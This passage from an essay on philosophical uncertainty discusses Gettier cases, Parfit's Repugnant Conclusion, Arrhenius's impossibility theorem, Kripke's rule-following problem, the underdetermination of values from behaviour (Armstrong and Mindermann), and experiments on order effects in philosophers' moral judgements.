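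A newer study by Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), *Registered Replication Report*, involved 4,724 people in 19 countries and regions. It used three stories in which someone identifies an object that has convincing counterfeits or lookalikes. In one, Darrel correctly names the species of a squirrel, although all the other animals around it belong to a nearly identical species that he would have mistaken for it. Each story had a lucky version like this one, an ordinary version without the lookalikes, and a version in which the belief was false. The table gives the percentage of people who said the character knew.

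| Story | Lucky true belief | Ordinary true belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 60 | 71 | 23 |
| Barn | 50 | 63 | 20 |
| Diamond | 18 | 35 | 10 |
| All three | 43 | 57 | 18 |

In every story, luck made people less willing to attribute knowledge, by 11 to 17 percentage points. The choice of story made a much bigger difference, with about 40 points separating the squirrel from the diamond, although both characters are lucky in the same way. Hall and colleagues suggest that people may be responding to features of the character unrelated to the criteria for knowledge. Stories about lookalikes are a harder test than Smith's coins, because Darrel is looking at the right squirrel and doesn't reason from anything false.

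Other differences between groups may be real. In *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey studied whether people attribute knowledge less often when a character's evidence is only apparent. Some of their results differed between the two countries. In Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, Machery and Stich maintain that philosophical intuitions in general vary significantly between demographic groups. People who agree about Gettier cases may also have different concepts of knowledge that all require more than justified true belief.

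So most people were probably already disposed to deny knowledge in at least some cases like Smith's, and Gettier probably discovered something that disposition implied. There is much weaker evidence that people share a single concept that settles every such case.

### Refuting a definition and finding a better one

Gettier refuted the old definition in a few pages, but more than sixty years later philosophers have not agreed on a replacement, despite proposing dozens of extra conditions. An obvious one is that the person must not have reasoned from anything false. This rules out Smith's case, because he reasoned from the false belief that Jones would get the job, but it doesn't rule out Darrel's.

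In 1994 the philosopher Linda Zagzebski explained why the repairs kept failing. If knowledge is defined as true belief plus some further condition, and a false belief can meet that condition, then we can always construct a counterexample. We start with a belief that meets the condition but is false through bad luck, then change the story so that the belief is true through good luck and still meets the condition. The new belief fits the definition, but most people would not call it knowledge because it is true only by luck. Smith's story follows this pattern. His evidence about Jones is misleading, but his conclusion is true anyway because of the coins in his own pocket.

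Zagzebski's argument fits the computation view well, because she started from one general verdict, that a belief true only by luck is not knowledge, and derived a result about infinitely many definitions that nobody had written down. Her argument also illustrates the difference between checking an answer and finding one, which made factoring so much harder than multiplying. A single case is enough to reject a definition, but an acceptable definition has to survive every case, and there may be no such definition. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, have concluded that knowledge cannot be broken down into simpler parts.

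A philosopher could also keep the old definition and reject the verdict. Brian Weatherson argued in 2003 that a simple and systematic theory of knowledge can be worth keeping even when it conflicts with a strong intuition about a case. Nearly everyone gave up the definition, but Gettier's deduction shows only that the definition, his two assumptions and the verdict can't all be right.

### A better world, one step at a time

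Philosophers have agreed much less about what to give up in population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit presented an argument that begins with a small, happy population, say 100 people with a welfare of 10 each, where 0 is the welfare of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

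We now add 100 people at 4, whose lives are worth living and whose existence makes no difference to the first 100. This is mere addition, and it doesn't seem to make things worse. A population of 200 people all at 8 seems better than this one, because the total rises from 1,400 to 1,600, the average rises from 7 to 8, and the inequality disappears. It follows that 200 people at 8 are better than 100 at 10.

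The same two steps work again. Add 200 people at 3.2, then move to 400 people who are all at 6.4. Each round doubles the population and reduces everyone's welfare by a fifth, so after n rounds there are

100 × 2ⁿ people at a welfare of 10 × 0.8ⁿ.

After 10 rounds there are 102,400 people at a welfare level of about 1.07, and after 20 there are about 105 million at 0.12. Their lives are barely worth living, but the argument implies that this population is better than the original 100 very happy people. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

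The argument has three premises. First, adding people with lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, makes the outcome at least as good as before. Second, if two populations are the same size, one with higher total welfare and no inequality is better. Third, "better than" is transitive, meaning that if C is better than B and B is at least as good as A, then C is better than A. Anyone who accepts all three premises but rejects the Repugnant Conclusion contradicts herself.

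Parfit's first premise was only that mere addition does not make an outcome worse. If some outcomes are too different to compare precisely, "not worse" doesn't imply "at least as good", which the argument needs. For example, a person may think that neither of two careers is better, and still think so after one offers slightly more pay. A chain of such comparisons can lead from a good outcome to a clearly worse one, even though no outcome in the chain is worse than the one before it. Parfit later relied on this kind of imprecision to resist the Repugnant Conclusion, and in doing so he worked out more exactly what his own premises implied.

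Other responses have unwelcome implications that a reader can calculate. Someone who ranks populations by average welfare can reject mere addition, because adding the 100 people at 4 lowers the average from 10 to 7. But adding one person in agony, at −10, lowers it only to 990 ÷ 101, or about 9.8. On this view, it is better to add one tormented person than 100 people with lives worth living. Another proposal is that an extra life improves an outcome only if its welfare is above a critical level, say 5. The 100 people at 4 then count for 100 × (4 − 5) = −100 and the tormented person for −10 − 5 = −15, so this view has the same implication.

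### Arrhenius's theorem

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a series of theorems showing that such trouble is unavoidable. One of them, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), uses five conditions. In slightly simplified form, they are:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
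- A slight gain for one person does not outweigh the difference between very good lives and barely good ones for some large enough number of other people.
- If one person is better off than many others, a slight loss to her can be worth it if enough of them rise to her new level.
- There is some number of people with bad lives such that adding any number of people with good lives would be at least as good as adding them.
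- Adding a large enough group of people with very good lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of people with terrible lives together with any number whose lives are barely worth living.

Arrhenius proved that no transitive ranking of populations satisfies all five, given a modest assumption about how finely welfare can vary. This holds even for rankings that don't compare every pair of populations. None of the conditions requires mere addition to be harmless, so rejecting that premise blocks Parfit's argument but not Arrhenius's proof. The average and critical-level views violate the fourth condition. A view that ranks populations by total welfare violates the fifth, because enough lives barely worth living would outweigh the terrible ones.

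This is logical uncertainty in the strict sense. Someone who found all five conditions obvious in 2010 was committed to a contradiction and could have discovered it by reasoning alone. A theorem prover could check the proof and, given a formal statement of the conditions, could in principle have found it.

### Which premise should go?

Arrhenius's proof doesn't show which condition is false, and neither does probability theory. Parfit's simpler argument illustrates this. At most three of the four claims made up of his three premises and the denial of the Repugnant Conclusion can be true, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 3. Someone who gives each claim a probability of 0.9 has a total of 3.6. A bettor could sell her one share in each for $3.60 and never have to pay back more than $3. Once she has seen the proof, she has to reduce the total by at least 0.6. She could lower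 every probability to 0.75, or keep three at 0.9 and lower the fourth to 0.3. Both changes remove the sure loss, and the proof gives her no reason to prefer either. A logical inductor would also bring the total down to 3 or less, but the general theorems about logical inductors don't determine which probabilities would fall.

Philosophers have responded differently. Torbjörn Tännsjö accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, and Larry Temkin has questioned whether "better than" is transitive. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), 29 philosophers and economists jointly declared that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. The signatories disagreed about much else. They were revising how much weight the field should give to a premise that everyone already understood, not announcing a new proof.

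A defender of the computation view can reply that the choice also follows from a person's values. Someone may care more about avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion than about the harmlessness of mere addition, and may not notice this until the proof makes her compare them. If she starts with such preferences among her principles, then they and the theorem together determine what she should give up.

This is a good reply when such a ranking existed before she met the argument. Someone who knew her well enough could then have predicted her choice, and she would have reached it whatever order she had met the arguments in. But if she could have gone either way, saying afterwards that her values favoured the premise she kept only renames her decision. The theorem alone can't distinguish the two situations, and neither can the disagreement among experts, who may have different values or may not have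 finished thinking.

### How often philosophers argue by deduction

Gettier, Parfit and Arrhenius all relied on deduction, but their work may not be typical of philosophy. In *Is Philosophy Exceptional?*, Mizrahi and Dickinson searched 435,703 texts published in philosophy journals between 1867 and 2014 for three kinds of argument. The premises of a deductive argument are supposed to guarantee its conclusion, while those of an inductive argument are supposed to make it probable. An abductive argument supports a theory by claiming that it best explains something. They identified each kind of argument by pairs of words that occurred close together, such as "therefore" with "necessarily" for deduction, "hence" with "probably" for induction, and "so" with "best explain" for abduction.

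When Mizrahi and Dickinson allowed up to ten words between the members of a pair, deductive pairs appeared in 7.0% of the texts in an average year, inductive pairs in 6.0% and abductive pairs in 1.2%. The order was the same with limits of three and six words. Deduction's lead shrank over the period, and in the most recent years inductive pairs were slightly more common. They also cite Joshua Knobe's study of papers about the mind. He classified 62% of his sample from 1960 to 1999 as using purely a priori methods, but only 12% of his sample from 2009 to 2013.

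The word counts are a crude measure. A writer can use "certainly" for emphasis, most arguments contain none of the listed pairs, and philosophers may have changed their vocabulary without changing how they argue. The study also covers only English-language journals.

Even an accurate count of inductive arguments would not refute the computation view, because a bounded reasoner often has to estimate what follows from her starting points before she can prove it. A logical inductor, for example, assigns probabilities to the possible values of a distant digit of pi based on how similar digits turned out. A philosopher who writes that a definition is "probably" wrong because the last twenty like it failed may also be estimating a logical consequence. Abductive arguments are harder to account for. Several theories may fit all of a person's verdicts, and if she prefers one because it explains them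 best, her conclusion follows from her starting points only if they include her standard of good explanation. The papers that Knobe counted suggest another limit of the view. When philosophers of mind rely on experiments, part of their uncertainty is empirical, and they could not have resolved it by thinking alone.

Counting deductive arguments can't confirm the view either. A published argument starts from premises the author has already chosen, and the words "therefore necessarily" appear in it whether she found those premises among her existing commitments or came to accept them for some other reason.

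People could follow both the case of Smith's coins and that of the growing population using concepts they already had. Readers of Gettier knew what "know", "justified" and "true" meant, and readers of Parfit could understand "mere addition" as soon as he described it in ordinary words. In both cases, people discovered that commitments that had seemed compatible were not, and anyone could check this in an afternoon once someone had found the right example or sequence of steps.

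## Do a person's concepts and values settle the answer at all?

All the verdicts a person has given or would give might fit several concepts that disagree about further cases. This could be true even of Gettier's readers, who seemed to be consulting a concept they already had when they denied that Smith knew. If nothing about a person picks out one concept of knowledge or fairness, as the definition of pi picks out one number, there may be no fact about which calculation her philosophical questions call for, and so no answer for her to be uncertain about.

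### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known argument of this kind in a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein. He imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to go on using "+" as she always has, she should answer 5, because what she meant by it was "quus". Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, gives the definition:

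x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has done fits both rules. She never told herself specifically that 68 + 57 is 125. She meant to apply the same rule as before, but the sceptic is asking which rule that was. If she recalls a general instruction, such as "count both heaps together", the sceptic can give "count" a deviant meaning too. The sceptic allows her perfect memory and access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour, and asks her to find a fact that makes it true that she meant plus.

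Nobody believes the quus hypothesis, and Kripke himself called the conclusion that words mean nothing "insane and intolerable". But some pairs of rules in philosophy are less far-fetched. Suppose one rule of fairness gives every person's loss the same weight, and another gives less weight to each further loss once a million people have suffered one. The two rules give the same answer in every case that most people ever meet, but they can give different answers about populations as large as those in Parfit's argument.

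The obvious reply is that she would have said 125 if someone had asked her last year. The computation view suggests the same reply, since it counts dispositions among a person's starting points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains two difficulties with it. First, her dispositions don't cover every sum. Some numbers are so long that she would die before taking them in, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those. Second, she is disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 = 28. If her dispositions determine what she means, then 28 is the right answer for her and she can never be wrong, which was also the fault in Yudkowsky's bad calculator.

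### Would a bigger brain decide it?

The strong form of the computation view gives the reasoner unlimited time and memory, so it relies on Simon Blackburn's reply to the first difficulty. A fragile glass would break if something struck it near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Blackburn suggested that a person may similarly be disposed to give the sum of two numbers too large for her ever to consider.

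Paul Boghossian objects that the two cases differ. We can imagine the glass near Alpha Centauri without changing it, but a person who could handle those numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody takes that as a sign that she could be world champion. It is also unclear which bigger brain to give her, since one would go on adding and another would switch to answering 5. If we say that only the first is an enlargement of her own brain, we are already assuming that she meant plus.

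Arithmetic allows a better version of the reply. Someone who adds in columns needs to know only the sums of single digits, with or without a carried 1 (10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases), and to have the habit of moving one column to the left. A person can have all of these dispositions, and together they yield an answer for numbers of any length. *Rule‐Following II* (Reiland 2024) describes a theory of this kind by Jared Warren, who builds complex dispositions out of simple ones. The sceptic can still ask what makes a move at the trillionth column the same habit as a move at the third, but this is a much weaker objection. Nobody has found a comparable set of small steps for judging whether something is fair or whether someone knows something.

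Warren deals with mistakes by counting only the answers a person would give, and give again on checking, when nothing such as drunkenness or exhaustion interferes with her thinking. Andrea Guardo asks why these dispositions to answer should determine what the person means, when her full set of dispositions, including those to make mistakes, is just as real. Most people would dismiss this question in arithmetic, but in ethics they often disagree about whether anger or grief interferes with a judgement or improves it.

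David Lewis answered the sceptic by appealing to simplicity. He argued that the best interpretation of a person assigns her the most natural meanings that fit what she does. Addition follows the same rule however large the numbers get, whereas the definition of "quus" needs an extra clause for large numbers. Kripke had objected that a person knows what she means by "+" without comparing hypotheses for simplicity. Reiland thinks such objections do little to weaken Lewis's view as an account of what thoughts are about. Naturalness could make it true that she means plus even if she never uses it as evidence of what she means.

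However, Lewis's answer creates a difficulty for the computation view. If naturalness helps determine what a word means, it can outweigh people's verdicts about cases. Weatherson's case for keeping the simple old definition of knowledge would then be stronger, and the common verdict about Smith might be a mistake. The person's concept would settle the question only with the help of a standard from outside her own dispositions.

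### Which calculation does a brain perform?

Readers raised a similar difficulty in 2008, in comments on the essay in which Yudkowsky called morality an abstracted idealized dynamic. A philosopher among them asked what determines which idealized process a person refers to when she says "right". If Bob and Sally disagree, the philosopher asked, what facts about them determine whether they are following different rules or one of them has made a mistake? Another reader answered that "right" refers to whatever computation the brain performs when someone wonders what she should do. The philosopher replied that the same question arises about the computation, because the physical facts about a brain fit many computations, depending on how one abstracts and idealizes.

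A third reader proposed that someone has made a mistake only if she would correct it once others showed it to her. The philosopher pointed out that by this test nobody can be stubbornly wrong. If Bob holds inconsistent moral beliefs and no argument changes his mind, the inconsistency becomes part of what he means by "right", and he makes no mistake in calculating what is right.

Toby Ord, whose summary Yudkowsky had rejected, asked for a statement precise enough for other people to apply, saying that a person judges that someone should do something if and only if certain natural facts hold. Yudkowsky replied that he found mainstream philosophy too vague for work on AI, and that he distrusted putting ideas in mathematical form when the ideas didn't justify it. A reader then proposed that when X judges that Y should do Z, X judges that Z solves a certain problem, which is implicitly defined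 by the mental machinery X and Y share.

Ord questioned this, noting that people judge that a psychopath shouldn't kill even when they know he doesn't share their machinery. An act that brings one person less fun and another more also does not obviously "solve" a list of questions about saving people and having fun without some way to weigh them. Finally, he asked whether the problem was the one a person has in mind now, including a request to add whatever she could be convinced of, or the one she would arrive at after all her thinking. The two could have different solutions, and "implicitly defines" could refer to either.

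The most direct answer to the charge of underdetermination was that it applies to everything. One reader wrote that physical facts never settle which computation a system performs, but that bridges stand even though engineers' models of them are imperfect. The claim about computation is plausible. For example, an electronic gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true". If low voltage stands for "true", the same gate computes "or", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. Hilary Putnam and John Searle went further and argued that every physical system performs every computation. *Computation in Context* (2024) replies that once the context supplies a particular way of regarding a system, the claim that it performs a given computation is far from trivial.

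The labels on a pocket calculator's keys and the intentions of its makers supply that way of regarding it. A moral thinker has no such labels, and as another commenter observed, natural selection "designed" people only to copy genes, whereas people design calculators to answer their questions. The comparison with bridges also confuses having an inaccurate model with having nothing definite to model. An engineer's model can be inaccurate because there is a definite bridge, but the philosopher's worry was that there might be no definite computation.

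### Two opposite explanations of one person

Swapping "true" and "false" turns one computation into another without changing the gate. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a similar swap can be made with a person's values. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation by how much she values it, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her policy π specifies what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward function explain the policy if p(R) = π.

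Suppose Nora passes a beggar on her way home. She gives him money when she is rested and walks past when she is tired. Here are two explanations of her behavior, with what she values scored +1 and the opposite scored −1.

| What Nora values | Rested: she gives | Tired: she walks past |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the beggar | +1 (good choice) | −1 (lapse) |
| Keeping her money | −1 (lapse) | +1 (good choice) |

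In the first explanation, tiredness makes Nora careless, and in the second, it frees her from worrying about how she looks to others. The same two explanations were possible for the judge who reversed the verdicts she gave when tired. Nora's values are opposite in the two rows, and so are the conditions under which she acts against them, but her behaviour is identical.

This works for anyone. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every score as if it had the opposite sign, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

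(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

For any explanation of a policy, there is therefore another that fits equally well but assigns the opposite values. Some explanations that nobody would take seriously also fit. For example, Nora might value doing exactly what she does and never make a mistake, or she might value nothing at all.

When theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for the twin needs only the original program and an instruction to reverse two signs. If a full account of Nora takes a million bits, her twin takes a million plus a small constant, so we can't choose between them by simplicity. The explanation on which she never errs is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation of any kind, because a short addition to the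 program for any explanation (p, R) is enough to produce it. The added code calculates the policy by applying p to R, then awards a point for every action that follows the policy.

A sensible account of Nora is probably much longer, because it has to say how strong each of her biases is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of someone's irrationality has to include such differences. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the sensible account longer, but they don't prove it. The results that are proved assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the single character "0".

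They assume that the investigator already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. In the computation view's terms, even a complete list of Nora's dispositions to act would not settle what she values. She may still have definite values, if they are facts about her brain that her behaviour doesn't reveal. But someone who thinks a person's values are just her dispositions to act can't appeal to any further fact.

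### Which added assumptions would help?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an investigator needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational or which values are likely, and that observation alone cannot supply them. An investigator who assumes that people choose better when they are rested will pick the first explanation of Nora, while one who assumes that people are more honest when they are tired will pick the second. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share many such assumptions.

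Looking inside the person may also help. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker and holds a full house, which Bob can beat only with four tens. Bob bets confidently, and Alice stays in. Perhaps she wants the money and trusts the odds, or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and trusts his confident manner. One program for Alice would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in if it was above one half. Another would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and stay in if it was below one half. Anyone who could read the program would know Alice's motive, provided that the part labelled as an estimate from the cards really was one. Brains have no labels, so the investigator still faces Kripke's question of what makes an internal state mean one thing and not another.

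de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more hopeful because values support one another. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, since a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values. In another example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she wants to avoid flu. Say that flu counts for −100 with her and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. If being vaccinated has no value in itself, its value to her is

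(−100 × 0.05) − (−100 × 0.20) = 15.

This partly answers the complaint that a person's dispositions don't cover every case, because it shows how values about familiar things can settle values about things the person has never considered. But it doesn't rule out Miriam's twin. If Miriam valued flu at +100, the vaccine would be worth −15 to her, and she would still get vaccinated if she always acted against her own interests. To exclude this possibility, we have to assume that people mostly act in favour of what they value. Almost everyone assumes this, and it rules out the most far-fetched explanations. It doesn't decide between the two accounts of Nora, because both have her acting on her values half the time.

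A more practical method is to learn from examples with known answers. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility result and train a system on behaviour paired with the goals behind it. In simulated robot tasks, the system could recover goals even from very poor demonstrations, as long as the new behaviour was of the same kind as in training. Ethics lacks this kind of training data, because nobody has a record of people's true values.

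Economists have a related problem when they infer preferences from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, without further restrictions, choices don't determine preferences, but some predictions about behaviour in new circumstances are still secure. Such predictions are often enough for an economist, but not for Nora if she is wondering whether her tired self or her rested self has the right idea.

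### Understanding without agreeing

Timothy Williamson gives a different argument against the idea that concepts contain answers. In his 2007 book *The Philosophy of Philosophy*, he argues that no truth is so trivial that a person must be disposed to accept it in order to understand the words. In one example, Peter holds the unorthodox view that "every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F. He also believes that there are no foxes and that the evidence for them is a hoax, so he rejects the sentence "Every vixen is a vixen". Yet he speaks English as well as anyone, and people can argue with him about foxes. If he later gave up his theory of "every", he would have changed his mind about logic without learning what a word meant.

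If Williamson is right, Schick's solution to the paradox of analysis fails, because it relies on connections that anyone with the relevant concepts would accept. A defender of the computation view can appeal instead to the whole pattern of a person's dispositions. Peter, for example, goes wrong about one odd sentence but would still identify a fox in a photograph. This makes the view harder to refute but also harder to use, because if any single disposition can be a mistake, the person needs some way to decide which ones to discount.

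Williamson thinks that such mistakes are common. In an interview with Liu, Wen and Ren (2026), in *Foundations and Extensions of Logic*, he says that people judge sentences of the form "if A, then C" by supposing A and asking whether they would then accept C. He argues that this procedure is implicitly inconsistent, so whatever "if" means, competent speakers sometimes use it wrongly. He compares these judgements to the common expectation that a stone whirled on a string will keep moving in a circle after someone lets go. Physics started from such expectations and later corrected some of them.

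Williamson also holds that epistemology studies knowledge rather than the concept of knowledge, much as chemists study gold rather than what people think about gold. If so, Smith's coins are evidence about knowledge itself, and the shared verdict could be wrong. A thought experiment of Putnam's shows how this might happen. On a distant planet, the lakes contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. In 1750, when nobody knew water's chemical composition, an English speaker and her double on that planet could have had identical dispositions, yet her word "water" referred to H₂O and her double's did not. What a concept applies to can therefore depend on the surroundings of the person who has it.

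Chalmers's version of the computation view can account for this example. The speaker of 1750 was already disposed to say that if the liquid in her lakes turned out to be H₂O, then water was H₂O. Her concept works like a rule that takes facts about the world as input, and she lacked the relevant facts. This reply turns part of her philosophical uncertainty into empirical uncertainty, which is no problem for a view that assumes the reasoner knows all the relevant facts. But the reply depends on her having a definite disposition for each way the world might turn out. Kripke's argument casts doubt on this, and Williamson would add that some of those dispositions may be wrong.

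### Values with gaps

None of these arguments shows that every philosophical question lacks an answer. A more moderate conclusion is that a person's concepts and values settle some questions and leave others open until she chooses. Suppose someone cares about people's total welfare and about equality, and ranks outcomes by

total welfare − w × (the gap between the best-off and the worst-off).

Suppose also that her reactions to cases show that w lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and that nothing about her narrows it further. Outcome A has a total of 100 and no gap, so it scores 100. Outcome C has a total of 130 and a gap of 20, so it scores between 118 and 126. C is better than A whatever w is, and she could discover this by calculation. Outcome B has a total of 110 and a gap of 20, so it scores between 98 and 106. Whether B is better than A depends on the exact value of w, which nothing about her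 determines.

She might describe herself as 60% sure that B is better, just as a logical inductor would settle on some probability for a statement that its axioms neither prove nor disprove. But her 60% would not be an estimate of anything. If she decides that w is 0.4, B scores 102 and is better than A, and many other comparisons also get answers that she can work out.

A person might prefer to let a wiser version of herself decide. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was long inclined to think that a person's idealized values determine what she should value, but he has come to doubt that they give her an authoritative standard. If different ways of idealizing her produce different values, she can't ask her idealized self which way is correct without first choosing which idealized self to ask. The approach can also make her too passive, because it treats the answer as something to discover when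 she may have to decide it herself.

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor points out that the lakeside retreat he imagines removes things that shape people's values outside it. The rest of the world is on pause, so nobody needs rescuing from poverty or illness, and a person on the retreat may lose the sense of urgency that would have led her to devote her life to such problems. She has to decide before she goes in whether that would make her judgement clearer or merely different. Gloor asks why someone competent to decide this should not be equally competent to form some of her moral convictions straight away. He thinks forming them straight away is reasonable for many people, since their intuitions about familiar moral questions may be more reliable than their intuitions about how to design a retreat.

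## Does the answer depend on the order in which arguments are met?

If a person's values leave a question open, her answer may depend on the order in which she happens to meet the arguments. Mathematicians don't have this problem when they work from the same consistent axioms, because the axioms alone determine what follows from them. Two mathematicians may prove theorems in different orders, and for a while they will know different things, but neither can disprove what the other has proved.

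Reasoning is path dependent when a person's final conclusion depends on the order in which she met the arguments. Where moral reasoning is path dependent, her starting concepts and values don't determine a single answer, so the strong form of the computation view fails.

### Dai's objection

Wei Dai raised this possibility in 2012 in *Morality Isn't Logical*, a reply to Yudkowsky's statement that morality is logic. Every system of logic Dai knew of has a method for checking, with high certainty, whether an argument is a proof. If the system is consistent and a proof passes the check, there is no proof of the opposite. Moral arguments have no such check, and later arguments often overturn earlier ones. For all we know, Dai wrote, someone reasoning about fairness "may just be taking a random walk" from one conclusion to the next.

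He gave the example of two essays that argue in opposite directions, one by multiplying and the other by dividing. Suppose a woman would give up an hour to save a stranger's life, and thinks that saving a million strangers matters a million times as much. She concludes that she should be willing to give up a million hours, which is longer than most lives. But suppose she starts by asking what she would give up to save the million, and her answer is a thousand hours. She divides by a million and concludes that saving one stranger is worth 3.6 seconds of her time. Both arguments start from a sacrifice she really would make, and both use the same principle. If she accepts whichever argument she meets first and explains away the other, her view of what she owes strangers depends on chance.

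Neither calculation contains a mistake. The two dispositions and the principle are inconsistent, like Parfit's premises, so she has to give up at least one of them. Logic guarantees the same conclusions in any order only if the premises stay the same. One reader of Dai's essay offered a valid moral proof: all lying is prohibited, this act would be a lie, so this act is prohibited. Another answered that if the lie keeps nuclear launch codes from a terrorist, people reject the conclusion and then the first premise. Every step in such an exchange can be valid even though the person ends up with different premises.

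Another reply compared present-day moralists to the Pythagoreans, the ancient Greek sect that studied numbers. The Pythagoreans had no strict definition of a number, quarrelled about whether irrational numbers exist, and might well have answered some questions differently depending on their mood. Later mathematicians still made the subject exact. Dai accepted the point but said he had claimed only that we don't yet know how to reason carefully about morality and that it might turn out to be impossible. He added that the reasoning that leads people to an exact definition of fairness differs from the reasoning they can use once they have one. This matters for the computation view because, even if the consequences of each exact definition don't depend on the order in which arguments are met, the choice between definitions still may.

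Yudkowsky's reply was more modest than his slogan. He said that his moral arguments appeal to implicit reasons for action, which he hoped were shared, and are not derived from axioms. He claimed only that these reasons have an "effective description", one exact enough to apply without relying on one's own moral feelings, and that any idealized version of them would too. Dai asked whether this meant more than that a brain runs some algorithm. If not, the claim is equally true of literary criticism. If it means that the reasons form a consistent set of axioms, nobody knows enough to say so. Dai's question is a good one because an algorithm can be definite and still give different outputs when it receives the same arguments in a different order.

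### Two ways to settle down

One reader suggested that moral thought is a weighted random walk, not a pure one. Whether the weighting makes the answer less sensitive to the order of arguments depends on where the weights lead. Two urns of coloured balls can illustrate this.

The first urn holds six red balls and four black ones. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. The proportion of red draws varies by chance at first, but with enough draws it settles at 0.6 in every run of the experiment.

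The second urn starts with one red ball and one black. After each draw, the person puts the ball back along with another of the same colour. If the first two draws are red, the urn holds three red balls and one black, and the chance of another red has risen from 1/2 to 3/4. Here too the proportion of red settles down with more draws, but at a different value in each run, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

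In a single run, the proportion settles whether the process is path-dependent or just noisy, so one run can't distinguish the two. Likewise, a philosopher whose opinion has stopped changing can't tell whether it depends on the order in which she met the arguments, since she has only one life to observe. An investigator has to compare people who started alike but met the arguments in different orders, and see whether further thought brings their views closer together.

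The philosopher who questioned Yudkowsky in 2008 had the second kind of process in mind. Suppose there are several ways to correct Bob's moral beliefs, each leading to a different conclusion that he would keep no matter what else he heard. Nothing would make any one of these conclusions the true output of Bob's original morality. Counting whichever one he happens to reach as the true output would bring back the problem that nobody could be stubbornly wrong.

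### Order effects among professional philosophers

Psychologists have long known that the order of questions affects people's moral judgements. Early studies tested people without philosophical training, so philosophers could reply that experts would do better, which Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this defence on professional philosophers and two comparison groups. They used pairs of cases about killing as a means or as a side effect, harmful acts and omissions, and moral luck (for example, whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely). The order of the cases affected all three groups to a similar degree.

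The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Among philosophers, 62% endorsed it after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. The order could therefore have a lasting influence, since a person who adopts a principle because of it may apply that principle for years.

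*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a larger study, which compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, with 921 academics from other fields. Everyone judged two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other case was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person in front of it. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

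People who saw Switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2 (slightly good), while people who saw it second gave it 4.2 (slightly bad). The average rating for Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. As a result, people who saw Switch second were more likely to give both acts the same rating, which amounts to denying that the difference between them matters.

| Who gave both acts the same rating | Switch first | Switch second |
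|---|---|---|
| All participants who saw Push | 24% | 45% |
| All participants who saw Drop | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The larger shift among ethics specialists may be due to chance, but there is no sign that expertise reduced the effect of order. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases were no less affected. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the other participants, yet order influenced them just as much.

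Wording had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody, so each saves 200 on average. When the first scenario philosophers saw described the options by how many people would be saved, 32% chose the gamble, compared with 79% when it described the same options by how many would die.

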